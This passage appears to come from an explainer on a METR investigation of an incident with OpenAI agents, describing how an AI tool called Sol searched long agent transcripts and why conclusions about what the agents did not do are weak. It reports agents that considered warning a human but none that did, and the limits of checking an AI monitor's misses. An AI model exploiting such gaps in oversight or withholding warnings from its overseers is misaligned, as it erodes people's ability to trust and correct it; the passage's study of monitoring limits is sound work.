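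METR's conclusions about what the agents did *not* do are weaker still. One search for agents that thought about warning a human returned ten cases. Between three and six were genuine, and none of those agents went on to warn anyone. People can easily check ten cases, but they can't check the rest of the transcripts for warnings that Sol missed. They would have to read a few hundred in full just to show with 95% confidence that Sol missed a warning in fewer than 1% of the transcripts it didn't flag. At a million tokens each, 300 transcripts would take almost 16,000 hours to read.

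METR says it is less confident in its account of this incident than in accounts of simpler ones that people can investigate by hand. It also says that without AI, an investigation like this would have been completely infeasible in the time available. The public has even less evidence to examine, because OpenAI allowed METR to publish only thirty passages of raw reasoning.
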